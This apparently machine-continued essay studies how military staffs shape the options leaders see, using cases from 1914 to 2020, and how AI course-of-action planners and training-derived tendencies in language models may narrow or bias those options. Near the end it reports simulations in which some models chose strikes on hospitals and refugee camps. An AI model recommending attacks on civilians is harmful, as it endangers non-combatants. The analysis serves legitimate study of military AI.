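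The two economic cases make the best comparison because they are only a few months apart. In August Nixon personally decided to stop exchanging dollars for gold and to put a surcharge on imports. By the autumn the departments were shaping policy again. Kohl noted that Kissinger was usually busy with other matters and often gave his economic staff too little support to compete with the departments. So leaders' attention probably explains much of the difference, though none of Kohl's cases was about plans for using force.

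Hoyt proposed applying the bureaucratic-politics account only when a group makes the decision, no member can settle it alone, and the members disagree. He thought the missile crisis did not meet the first two conditions because Kennedy made the main decisions himself. But officers writing a war plan may meet all three even when everyone knows that the president will decide alone.

### What attention can't do

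Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, observe that much of the bureaucracy's power in ordinary times comes from the president's inability to attend to everything. A crisis gets his attention but may leave him little time. Krasner conceded that a president in a short crisis may have to accept options he could have changed with more time. Monten and Bennett also cite Krasner and Art for the view that presidential control explains the choice among options better than it explains where the options came from.

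A leader must also know that something is missing. Suppose that a president gives close attention to half of the decisions in which a good option is missing, and notices the gap in 40 percent of those. Even if his staff always obeys, he will get the missing option in only

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

or one case in five. The numbers are invented, but they show how a president with complete authority could still usually choose from the list that his staff gave him.

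When somebody does notice, what happens next is evidence about why the option was missing. There are four main explanations:

| Explanation | What to expect when an outsider insists | Other evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine: the staff looked only near its existing plans | The option appears quickly, using existing forces, and the staff doesn't much mind | No record that anyone had considered it |
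| Interest: the option would have cost the organization something | The staff delays, or finds a new objection whenever someone answers the last one | Resistance ends when the organization no longer stands to lose |
| Lack of capability | The option appears only after new forces or equipment arrive | A rival staff reaches the same conclusion |
| Sound military judgment | The staff can write the option up but advises against it | Experts with nothing at stake give the same reasons |

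More than one explanation can be true of the same option.

### Mobilization in 1914

Allison's claim that the tsar had no partial option needs qualifying, because Nicholas II did order a partial mobilization. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, a civilian, first proposed it on 24 July 1914. Nicholas ordered it five days later, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia on 28 July, calling up 13 corps for use against Austria alone. About a day later, on the afternoon of 30 July, Sazonov persuaded him to mobilize the whole army instead.

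The generals objected that a partial mobilization would disrupt the timetable for a general one. If Germany then came to Austria's aid, Russia could not defend its western frontier. They had no good plan for fighting Austria alone because they had long expected to fight Germany too. The mobilization schedule of 1890 already had two versions, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, but the difference between them was where Germany was expected to direct its main attack.

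In November 1912, during the First Balkan War, the tsar and his war minister wanted to mobilize against Austria, but the prime minister talked them out of it. The staff then had 20 months to prepare a proper plan for doing so, so surprise is a poor excuse for not having one. The best explanation would be judgment if the staff's papers showed that officers had studied such a plan and rejected it because Germany was sure to intervene, and habit if nobody had studied one.

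Other work on 1914 gives the timetables a smaller part in causing the war. The political scientist Jack Levy concluded that alliances, leaders' interests and their troubles at home had already made war likely when the archduke was assassinated. Leaders had a little room to maneuver, and less as the crisis went on. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), rejected the idea that military plans took control away from politicians. He argued that the Russians understood how likely full mobilization would make war, and mobilized because they thought war was coming anyway. In a later essay, which an H-Diplo/ISSF forum discusses, he found that German, Russian and French leaders were all thinking in terms of preventive war.

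A chapter in *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014) argues that the Russians mobilized to show resolve, hoping to deter a war they did not want. This is closer to Levy's view of Russian aims than to Trachtenberg's. Routine probably explains why the plan for partial mobilization was so poor. But on either view, the tsar gave it up mainly because he and his ministers came to think it was inadequate, based on a judgment about Germany.

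Germany is the better case for Allison. On 1 August a telegram from London led the Kaiser to believe that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. In 1913 his staff had stopped updating its plan for a main deployment in the east. That night a second telegram showed that the British offer was a misunderstanding, which ended the argument.

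After the war Hermann von Staabs, who had run the general staff's railway section, wrote a book arguing that the railways could have moved most of the army east by the middle of August. He had his professional pride to defend, and nobody tested the claim. If he was right, Moltke's objection was about routine or strategy rather than railways. If not, the army lacked the capability that day because it had dropped its plan for an eastern deployment the year before.

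Austria's leaders could not easily stop halfway either. On 28 July the Kaiser had suggested that they occupy Belgrade, just across the river from Austrian territory, and then negotiate. Earlier imperial armies had crossed the Danube to take the city quickly. But according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, the 1914 plan was to attack from the west, through the mountains, for surprise. Belgrade would fall only after the army had taken large parts of Serbia. Nobody in Vienna insisted on a different plan, so we cannot tell how long one would have taken.

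The same army's plans did include one choice, whether to concentrate on Serbia or on Russia. *The First World War* recounts that the chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had said he needed to know by the fifth day of mobilization. Until then he could stop or reroute the trains without losing much time. A real option can therefore expire before a leader knows that he needs it.

### The nuclear war plan

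The first integrated American plan for nuclear war, SIOP-62, offered a president very little choice. The Joint Chiefs approved it in December 1960. Scott Sagan's *SIOP-62* (1987) reproduces Kennedy's September 1961 briefing on the plan. The full force would have delivered more than 3,000 weapons against more than 1,000 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The plan's variations mostly reflected how much warning the forces would get, rather than what a president might want to achieve.

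In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan recounts that David Shoup, the commandant of the Marines, asked whether the United States could leave China out of the plan if China wasn't fighting. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, replied that it could, but that he hoped nobody would think of it because it would spoil the plan. Power was evidently aware of the option, and he did not say that his bombers were incapable of it.

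McNamara demanded more options soon after he took office in 1961, and the plan that followed in 1962 had five main ones. One would have spared cities at first, but all were still very large. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff worked with Pentagon civilians on a much smaller attack. Within weeks they had sketched a surprise strike with existing bombers on 88 aim points, less than a tenth as many as in the full plan. The sketch was terrifying, but it suggests that the official plan lacked small options for reasons other than a shortage of aircraft.

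Presidents still had trouble getting limited options. Nixon received his briefing on the war plan in January 1969, and Kissinger soon began asking for such options. Nixon did not sign a directive requiring them until January 1974, and the first war plan based on it took effect in January 1976, seven years after the briefing. Documents that William Burr published at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show Kissinger complaining repeatedly about how little he was getting. Much of the progress came after 1972, from a Defense Department panel.

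This is hard to reconcile with Krasner's confidence, since the president and his closest aide both wanted the options. But they also wanted many other things, including an end to the war in Vietnam, and their intermittent attention may not be the kind Krasner had in mind. Unusually, the planners in Omaha also kept the target lists from the president's own staff, so he couldn't recombine the programs.

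All four explanations have some merit here. Planners had designed one big attack and revised the plan each year. A long target list helped justify a large bomber and missile force, so Strategic Air Command had an interest in keeping it long. Changing a missile's target took crews hours until new equipment arrived in the 1970s. Officers also had a serious argument that a small strike would leave the enemy able to make a large one. But capability can't explain why there were no options for small bomber strikes, and Power's answer to Shoup makes simple oversight unlikely. That leaves interest and judgment. Knowing whether planners with no stake in the size of the force, such as an ally's, also preferred one huge attack would help separate the two.

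### The Gulf in 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the head of Central Command, gave President George H. W. Bush two options: a punitive strike by carrier aircraft, or an existing contingency plan to send 100,000 to 200,000 troops to the region. As Monten and Bennett recount, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney thought this range too narrow. On the same day, 2 August, he told two military aides to go to their own services for more options, especially immediate air strikes. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told one of the aides to stop "freelancing".

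Cheney's demand for more choice quickly produced an alternative. Two days later Schwarzkopf briefed Bush on a campaign using only air strikes. But Cheney joined Powell in opposing any plan that relied on air power alone, and on 6 August Bush approved the deployment from the existing contingency plan.

Air Force planners in Washington then wrote a much fuller version, Instant Thunder. Schwarzkopf had asked them for it on 8 August, while his own air staff was busy moving units to Saudi Arabia. It called for six days of intensive bombing, much of it against leadership, communications and electricity in Iraq itself. The planners hoped it would make a ground war unnecessary, while Powell and Schwarzkopf, both Army officers, saw it as preparation for one. Each side took the view that suited its own service, which fits an explanation based on interest. But the planners also had no training in planning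 a ground attack, which could explain why they left one out.

The ground plan had a worse reception. In late September Bush asked for an offensive option, and Schwarzkopf's staff hurriedly wrote one that used only the forces already in the region or on their way. At briefings on 10 and 11 October his chief of staff, Major General Robert Johnston, described an attack straight into the Iraqi defenses in Kuwait. Powell and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, asked about going around them to the west. Johnston said a first analysis indicated that the ground there would not support heavy armor. He also warned that Schwarzkopf would need three more heavy divisions.

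Scowcroft was "appalled" by the plan, and Cheney had his own staff design another, which would put troops in western Iraq to distract the Iraqi army. Cheney later said he wanted the military to understand that he would get an offensive option one way or another. Powell flew to the Gulf to ask Schwarzkopf what he would need. On 30 October, about three weeks after the briefing, Bush agreed to increase the force from 230,000 to 500,000. The Army eventually carried out a huge attack around the western flank.

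The shortage of troops was real, and the flanking attack became practical only after a second Army corps arrived, as the explanation from capability would predict. But the desert had not changed between October 1990 and February 1991, when American tanks crossed it. The claim about the terrain was hasty and would have removed the best option from the list if nobody had questioned it.

Some civilians suspected that military leaders were trying to avoid a war. Scowcroft thought the October briefing sounded like the work of "people who didn't want to do it". His deputy, Robert Gates, said the White House had come to see very large troop requests partly as a way to dissuade presidents from using force. Powell and Schwarzkopf did prefer to give sanctions more time. But a desire for a larger budget would have given them a reason to favor war, since defense spending was falling and a war would have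 shown why the country needed the Army.

Monten and Bennett think a better explanation is organizational culture, meaning shared beliefs about what the organization does and how it should do it. Officers of Powell's generation left Vietnam convinced that the country should fight with overwhelming force or not at all. Some took risks to say so. In December Schwarzkopf's deputy, General Calvin Waller, annoyed the White House by telling reporters that the ground forces would not be ready by the United Nations deadline of 15 January. The ground attack began on 24 February, so his advice looks more like sound judgment than obstruction.

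Culture doesn't need its own row in the table. A belief left over from the last war can be a routine way of thinking or a good judgment, depending on whether it is still true and whether the people who hold it would give it up if it weren't. But culture does explain why people might leave out an option even when they haven't forgotten it and gain nothing by omitting it.

A lack of capability can itself result from a service's preferences, as the proposed Marine landing in Kuwait shows. Several Marine commanders wanted to assault the coast from the sea, but Schwarzkopf decided against it, partly because clearing the mines would take too long and too many lives would be lost. The Navy was short of minesweepers because it had spent its money for years on ships that better fit its idea of itself, so it had to rely heavily on its allies' minesweepers. No president could have fixed that shortage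 between August and January.

### Troops for Afghanistan in 2009

In the autumn of 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, gave President Obama three options for reinforcement. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), they were about 10,000 troops mostly to train Afghans, 40,000 for a counterinsurgency campaign, and 85,000 for a bigger one. McChrystal recommended 40,000. He did not include a plan for about 20,000 troops who would hunt insurgents and train Afghan forces without trying to protect most of the population.

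Vice President Biden wanted this option, and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped to develop it. In Woodward's account, Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman, did not want to send it to the White House, and the president had to insist. At a meeting on 11 November, Obama complained that the military had still given him only one real choice. In the end he largely wrote his own option and dictated its terms. On 1 December he announced 30,000 more troops and said they would start to come home in July 2011.

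Nobody had overlooked the smaller plan, and the forces for it existed, so routine and capability are weak explanations. Mullen and McChrystal said that it would fail. The Army and Marine Corps manual on counterinsurgency, which General David Petraeus had overseen in 2006, gave some support to their demand for large numbers. It suggested at least 20 troops or police for every 1,000 residents, which for a population of about 28 million would be

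28,000,000 × 20/1,000 = 560,000

The total force in 2009, including Afghan forces, was roughly half of what the manual called for. Adding 20,000 or 40,000 troops would not have closed the gap, so the manual can't be the reason one number was considered acceptable and the other not worth showing to a president.

Some of Obama's aides thought the generals were trying to limit his choices. Gates, by then defense secretary, denied in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that there was a plot. The officers may simply have believed in a method they thought had worked in Iraq. But even when officers are right to oppose an option, they should advise against it rather than keep it from the person who has to decide. The Taliban's victory in 2021 doesn't show who was right, because nobody tried the smaller plan.

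### Killing Soleimani

The United States killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, in Baghdad on 3 January 2020. Officials had offered President Trump this option, but some of them reportedly did not expect him to take it. The *New York Times* reported the next day that they had presented it as the most extreme response to attacks by Iranian-backed militias, and that the Pentagon had often offered presidents unlikely options to make the others look better. Trump at first chose air strikes on a militia. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad on 31 December, he decided to have Soleimani killed, which stunned some of his top military advisers, according to the *Times*.

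If the report is right, officials included an extreme option that they did not expect the president to choose, and he chose it. But other evidence suggests the option was serious. NBC News reported that seven months earlier Trump had approved killing Soleimani if Iranian aggression led to an American's death. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, later wrote that in 2019 he had ordered work on plans for such a strike. Drones killed Soleimani within days of Trump's decision, which also suggests that a workable plan existed, and officials would hardly have needed one if they only wanted to frighten the president.

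Both accounts may be true, because the officers who prepared the strike may not have been the officials who decided how to present it. Minutes of the first briefing could help settle the matter by showing whether anyone argued for the strike on its merits.

### When insisting works

Leaders who insisted usually got something, but it took anywhere from one night in 1962 to seven years for limited nuclear options. Presidential attention alone doesn't explain the difference. Obama gave Afghanistan a great deal of attention and still waited weeks for an option that needed no new equipment. Kennedy and Cheney had an easier time partly because they could describe what they wanted in a sentence. They also wanted only a shorter target list or a different use of aircraft that were ready to fly, whereas Nixon and Kissinger wanted to change a plan they could barely see.

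Leaders also benefited from having a second source of plans. Cheney had aides who could go to other services, Biden had Cartwright, and the civilians who worked with Kaysen knew enough about bombers to write a rival attack plan. Krasner's claim that presidents can compel alternatives is therefore most convincing when someone outside the responsible staff knows enough to write one. When only one organization has that knowledge, as with the nuclear target lists, a president who demands a new option may still have to wait for people who don't want to provide it.

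These cases probably make leaders look more successful than they are, because historians seldom record an option whose absence nobody noticed. One option that nearly went unnoticed came up in October 1990, when General Merrill McPeak, the new Air Force chief of staff, told Powell that if there was to be an offensive, the Air Force would prefer to start soon, before the Iraqis could dig in. Powell said the other services needed more time, and the other chiefs agreed with him. McPeak did not take the argument to Cheney or Bush, so neither had a reason to ask for the option of an early start.

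## How an AI planner arrives at courses of action

An AI planner is an AI system that produces courses of action for a commander or staff, usually with a language model, a program that learned to write by training on large amounts of text. It works quickly and could give leaders a second source of plans. But people make many choices before it starts, and each choice can carry old plans and habits into the new options.

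Armed forces publish little about the AI planners they use. One of the fullest open descriptions is *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, by the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026). Their planner would follow the steps of a human staff by analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them in a simulated battle and recommending one. It is a proposal rather than a tested product, but American trials and prototypes fill in some of the details.

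### Stating the problem and preparing the data

Canter (2026) observes in *Automating the Action Officer*, from his own time in the job, that tasks sometimes reach staff officers by word of mouth or only partly formed. Somebody has to turn such a task into a problem that software can work on. In the South Korean design, a language model reads the written order from a higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, the purpose, the constraints and the desired end state. In one example, a battalion must secure a hill and a road. The planner can search for many ways to take the hill, but its search doesn't cover whether the battalion needs the hill, because the higher commander has already decided that.

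Park and colleagues leave strategy out of their design because it also involves diplomacy and politics. This is sensible for a battalion, but a planner with the same limits could not have suggested that Kennedy trade away the missiles in Turkey.

In 2022 the US Air Force developed a model that splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each decision feeds into the next. An officer decides whether an object should become a target, then which weapon suits it, and then what actions the attack requires. A tool for generating courses of action therefore starts after someone has chosen the target and the weapon.

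Colonel Jonathan Zall, who created the model, wanted it to describe how command ought to work rather than how it works now. He also hopes the tools will offer "a rich set of options" that counterbalance human biases. So a service can use this step to preserve its old routines or to get away from them. Either way, the service decides which questions the companies write software to answer.

A vendor or a staff officer must also clean the data, because different systems may give the same aircraft different names or record fuel in different units. They reconcile the entries and decide what to do about gaps. If an allied air base is missing from the table, no option will use it.

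### Bringing in doctrine and past plans

Developers can train a model on doctrine, write doctrine into its standing instructions, or have the system search a library for relevant passages and add them to what the model reads (retrieval). The service writes the doctrine and the old plans, while the developer or vendor usually decides how the planner uses them. Stored routines enter the planner most easily through this material. If the library contains only large air campaigns, the planner's suggestions will probably resemble them.

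Doctrine also affects the planner's picture of the enemy. In the South Korean design, developers train a model on the enemy's doctrine to estimate where unseen units are. If that doctrine puts command posts on high ground and artillery on the far slopes of hills, the model will place the unseen ones there, and the map will show them with dashed lines. These estimates are useful as long as the enemy follows his doctrine, but if he doesn't, the planner will test every friendly option against enemy units in the wrong places.

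Some developers treat agreement with doctrine as a goal. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) proposes a framework for "doctrinal consistency", but also notes that major doctrine changes only every five to seven years, while important new technologies arrive every 18 to 24 months. A planner that scores well on consistency could therefore be applying rules that are older than the weapons in its plans.

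### Generating candidates

The model then writes candidate courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the instructions given to the model in an early research prototype, which used a version of GPT-4 that is now long out of date. The instructions listed six forms of maneuver, including frontal attack and infiltration, along with four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The model had to give every friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. There was no command to wait or withdraw.

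Even this short list allows a vast number of plans. The test scenario, in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, had 16 friendly units and 17 enemy ones. If each friendly unit attacks one enemy unit, the number of possible assignments is

17^16 ≈ 4.9 × 10^19

and every one of them is an attack. The Army Research Laboratory has since turned the prototype into an experimental platform, which it took to a large Army exercise in California in July 2026. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the program's manager still describes it as "fusing generative AI with hard-won military expertise and doctrine".

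Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. That may be nearly true for moving a battalion up a hill, but it can't be true for reaching a political goal, because nobody can list every way to do that.

### Removing some and ranking the rest

The planner next discards candidates that break a constraint, such as an attack on a target beyond the aircraft's range. Users supply some constraints and developers write others into the software. If a constraint is missing, bad options remain. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that some tools in an Air Force trial in the summer of 2025 did not account for the fact that an infrared-guided weapon may not work in cloudy weather (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

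A mistaken constraint is harder to notice because it removes good options before anyone sees them. If an officer in October 1990 had told an AI planner that tanks could not cross the desert west of Kuwait, the planner would have discarded every version of the flanking attack. Powell and Scowcroft could ask about the flank at a briefing, but they might never have thought to check the planner's terrain table for the mistake.

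Ranking requires somebody to decide what counts as better. Park and colleagues propose to compare courses of action by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability. Suppose that a developer uses only the first two and scores each option as

*p* − *w* × *L*

where *p* is the chance of success, *L* is the share of the force lost, and *w* is the weight on losses. Option A has a 0.8 chance of success and would lose 30 percent of the force. Option B has a 0.7 chance and would lose 10 percent. If *w* is 0.3, A wins by 0.71 to 0.67. If *w* is 1, B wins by 0.6 to 0.5. A commander who sees only the ranking may not realize that somebody in another building chose the weight.

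The simulated battle can favor familiar plans too. Park and colleagues suggest training the simulation on doctrine, past combat and courses of action that officers judged best in tactical discussions. Doctrine would then help generate the options and grade them. In the COA-GPT test, the scoring deducted ten points whenever a unit retreated over a bridge it had crossed, so a plan to draw the enemy forward by falling back over that bridge would have lost points.

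### The trial at Nellis

The best-known test of such tools is a 2025 Air Force trial, the third in a series called DASH, which a unit from Nellis Air Force Base hosted at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account, written by Henley, a public affairs writer. Six companies and one team from the host unit built tools, and American, Canadian and British operators worked with them in a simulated battle. The problems included long-range attacks, space and cyber challenges, and moving aircraft to new bases.

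The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Ninety-seven percent of the best tool's solutions were "viable and tactically valid". Human crews typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard.

This is not a simple comparison of people with software. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that the 97 percent came from a single vendor, which had standardized the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before running its software on the problem. If the human crews worked from the original material, some of the 18 minutes that the tool saved came from the vendor's preparation. The figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance.

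The trial was a two-week sprint, which is very different from regular use in a headquarters, but the companies may have been working on the problem for longer than that. In September 2024, the U.S. Air Force had given eight software companies the same task, generating battle courses of action, and Claude said that many vendors from the second DASH trial stayed on for the third.

Operators had to add the effects of weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was skeptical at first and came to trust the tools more, but she described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. The organizers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs.

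The result still has some value, because even if preparing the data took the vendor hours, a staff could do that work once and then ask for new options all day. The low human score is harder to interpret, because Henley does not report who judged the options, by what method, or how many there were. Fewer than half of the options from trained operators passed, which suggests the problems were very hard or the test was strict about details. A crew with a sound idea for an attack might fail because it miscounted the tankers, a mistake that software seldom makes.

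### Viable options and varied options

"Viable" here means roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the available forces. The term applies to each plan separately, and the Air Force reported no measure of how varied the plans were as a set. A tool could therefore score 100 percent by offering the same viable attack ten times with slightly different takeoff times.

The number of options doesn't measure variety either. In the second DASH trial, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, according to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The task was to match weapons to targets. Three hundred sounds like a very wide search, but ten routes, five refueling plans and six sets of supporting aircraft are enough to produce it:

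10 × 5 × 6 = 300

Those numbers are invented, but Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the trials, gave a similar explanation of what he called a "rich solution space". His example was a bomber that can approach from several directions, each with its own risks and need for support. The choice of direction may decide whether the crew survives, but a president deciding whether to bomb at all would regard all the approaches as a single option.

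The published counts don't agree well. Claude said the algorithm produced ten courses of action to the human team's three, while the official account claimed 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Different tools and ways of counting could explain the gap. Either figure could be right, because no one has defined when two options count as different.

A long list of similar options can even hide an unusual one. Suppose that a planner generates 290 versions of an air strike and ten versions of a blockade, and that the ranking favors neither. The chance that the top three are all air strikes is

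(290/300) × (289/299) × (288/298) ≈ 0.90

So a leader who receives three options will probably not hear about the blockade, even though the planner found it. The designer could fix this by grouping similar candidates and showing the best from each group. Goecks and Waytowich instructed their model to explain how each course of action differed significantly from the others. But in the prompt they published for their test, they asked for only one course of action at a time, so the model had nothing to compare it with.

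### Planners in use by late 2026

The most widely used American system is the Maven Smart System, which brings intelligence and operational data together for commanders. It had more than 50,000 users by May 2026, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. American forces used it in that year's campaign against Iran. Stanley credited it and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets and shortening targeting timelines "from days into seconds". This is an official's claim about handling targets, and it doesn't show whether anyone considered a wider range of options for dealing with Iran.

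Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, builds on the same foundations. Its software agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra. MeriTalk reported that the agents are also meant to support operational planning.

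The announcement promises rigorous testing but gives no test results for the speed claim. It also emphasizes that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. This is an important safeguard, but even a commander who makes every decision depends on whoever or whatever decided which findings became options.

Users now build agents as well. By May, according to Stanley, the department had deployed more than 60,000 through its general AI platform, GenAI.mil. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official who was not part of Agent Network said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. If a planning section writes its usual checklist into an agent's instructions, the agent will keep following that routine, and the next officer to use it may not know the checklist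 is there.

Thunderforge is aimed more directly at large military plans. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reported that Thunderforge would help draft plans and wargame alternative courses of action, first for the Pacific and European commands. The Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge's tools in an annual headquarters exercise that June, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

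Some of Thunderforge's agents critique plans that people have written, rather than generating options, and flag weaknesses the planners missed, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Such an agent might have pointed out the swamp at the Bay of Pigs. But because it would have started from the staff's plan, it would have been more likely to improve the landing than to suggest calling it off.

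In an advertisement for an eBook, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company claims that its agents cut planning time by 36 percent. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an item in Breaking Defense about the same eBook, gives a narrower figure. An unnamed defense research organization found that teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Mission analysis is only the first part of planning. If it takes 30 percent of the total time, and the tools shorten it by 36 percent, the overall saving is

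0.30 × 0.36 = 0.108

or about 11 percent. That would still be useful to a busy staff, but the advertisement suggests more than three times as much.

### Wider search or faster recombination

The public evidence mostly shows AI planners recombining known elements faster. The tools at Nellis combined known aircraft, weapons and routes to solve problems that the Air Force had defined. The developers watched human crews before building their tools for the second trial, and the host unit's veteran operators wrote the scenarios for a later one, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This approach is good for making software that operators will trust, but less promising for finding what they have overlooked.

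In the COA-GPT experiment, human feedback raised the plans' average score and probably made the plans more alike. The feedback consisted of the same two instructions each time, including one to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. Scores varied less after the feedback, and Goecks and Waytowich attributed the spread in scores mainly to differences among the plans, because the game involved little chance. The test was small, and its evidence about variety is weak and indirect because two very different plans can earn the same score.

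Some projects do aim at novelty. Ender's Foundry, a Pentagon simulation project, is supposed to develop new tactics using data from live exercises. A program that learns by trial and error in a simulator can discover moves that are in no manual, provided the simulator allows them. According to *Media Monitor*, AI agents can also build in hours a scenario that used to take specialists weeks, so a staff could test an idea it would once have dismissed as not worth the trouble.

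Competing vendors could widen the search too. The Air Force Research Laboratory has built government-owned software that lets several companies' tools plug into one system, which resembles the Navy's use of separate teams for Polaris. Different vendors will help less if their tools share the same underlying model, cleaned data and list of 52 decisions.

Recombination still has some value. A planner that can rework targets and sorties in a minute would make an option like Kennedy's missiles-only strike much easier to get, as long as the leader or an aide knew to ask for it and could change the target list.

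For options further from the plans on file, the limits come largely from the software built around the language model. A general model's training data covers blockades, embargoes and secret trades as well as air campaigns. A user who gives the model the goal without a target list can ask for any of these, though its training may lead it to favor some of them. A fair test would use an invented crisis, because the missile crisis is in every model's training data, and would leave one good option out of the planner's library of plans. Some runs would start with a target and others with only the political goal. If the missing option appeared only in the runs that started with the goal, the main obstacle would be the way the staff had stated the problem.

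## Tendencies that training gives a planner

A language model may favor some options over others even when it has no plan library, doctrine or target list to work from. A training-derived tendency is a stable lean in a model's outputs that comes from its training rather than from the user's problem. A model that suggests a blockade because the order it has just read mentions many ships is responding to the problem. If it suggests blockades in every kind of crisis, however the user words the question, its training is the more likely cause.

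*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses "tendency" for any pattern in a model's outputs, but attributes the pattern to the model only if it survives changes that should not matter, such as repeating the question or reordering the options. By that standard, a single alarming move in a wargame is weak evidence about the model that made it.

### Four possible sources

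A tendency can come from the text a model learned from, the answers its developer rewarded afterward, rules the developer imposed, or later tuning on military material.

If a planner never proposes a secret trade like the one over the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, the cause may be its training text, since the trade stayed secret for years and many accounts of the crisis credit Kennedy's firmness alone. Another possible cause is the later training, in which developers reward the model for answers that people or other models prefer in comparisons. Those judges may have liked plans that sounded resolute. The developer may also have written a rule against helping to deceive the public, and a secret trade requires such deception. Or a contractor may have tuned the model on field manuals, which explain tasks such as attacking a bridge but don't cover negotiation.

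How a staff can get the missing option depends on why the model leaves it out. If the training text contained too little about the option, the staff could give the model some case histories. If tuning on the manuals caused the omission, the staff could go back to the untuned model. If the cause is the rewards or the rules, only the developer can easily change them.

Companies already sell models tuned for military work. In November 2024 Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 meant for generating courses of action, among other uses, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* describes two models trained on 336 doctrinal publications and on data about campaigns since 1900. Its headline results cover the plausibility of the models' scenarios and the models' speed. They don't show whether the training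 made the models more likely to recommend force, which matters to anyone planning to use them.

### Tracing a lean to its source

Comparing two companies' models can't separate these causes, because the companies use different text, rewards and rules. In a better experiment, researchers would take two models that have only learned to predict text, A and B, and tune copies of each on two sets of examples, 1 and 2, to produce models A1, A2, B1 and B2. If A1 and A2 recommended force in 40 and 38 percent of crises, and B1 and B2 in 22 and 20 percent, the tendency to recommend force would depend mainly on the original text. If A1 and B1 both scored about 40 percent and the other two about 20, it would depend mainly on the tuning.

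*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies this design to cognitive biases, the regular departures from logical choice that psychologists study. Earlier work had found more bias in models after tuning, but the tuning might only have brought out biases that were already there. The paper concludes that the biases start with the pretraining text and that tuning modifies them. Military tendencies could work differently, because a company has a much stronger reason to train a model away from recommending nuclear strikes than away from an ordinary error of judgment.

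The effects of rules and military material are simpler to test. A developer can run a model through the same crises with and without a rule, and anyone with an open model can compare its responses to those crises before and after tuning it on military manuals. The main experiments on war and foreign policy instead compare finished models. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why the models they tested differ, because the developers don't disclose their data and methods.

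In work by Touchent, which Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Each model was the same in both languages, so the difference could reflect what people have written about nuclear weapons in each language. But a developer may also have rewarded different answers in the two languages.

### Differences between finished models

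In October 2025, Drinkall published simulations of an air conflict among six invented nations. One model played all six for 14 turns, picking three actions per nation each turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1), with ten set in each of three regions.

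Llama attacked a civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini. Only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. The region made no significant difference. All three models hit dual-use targets about 15 to 17 times per simulation.

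These numbers look different beside the number of opportunities. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make

6 × 3 × 14 = 252

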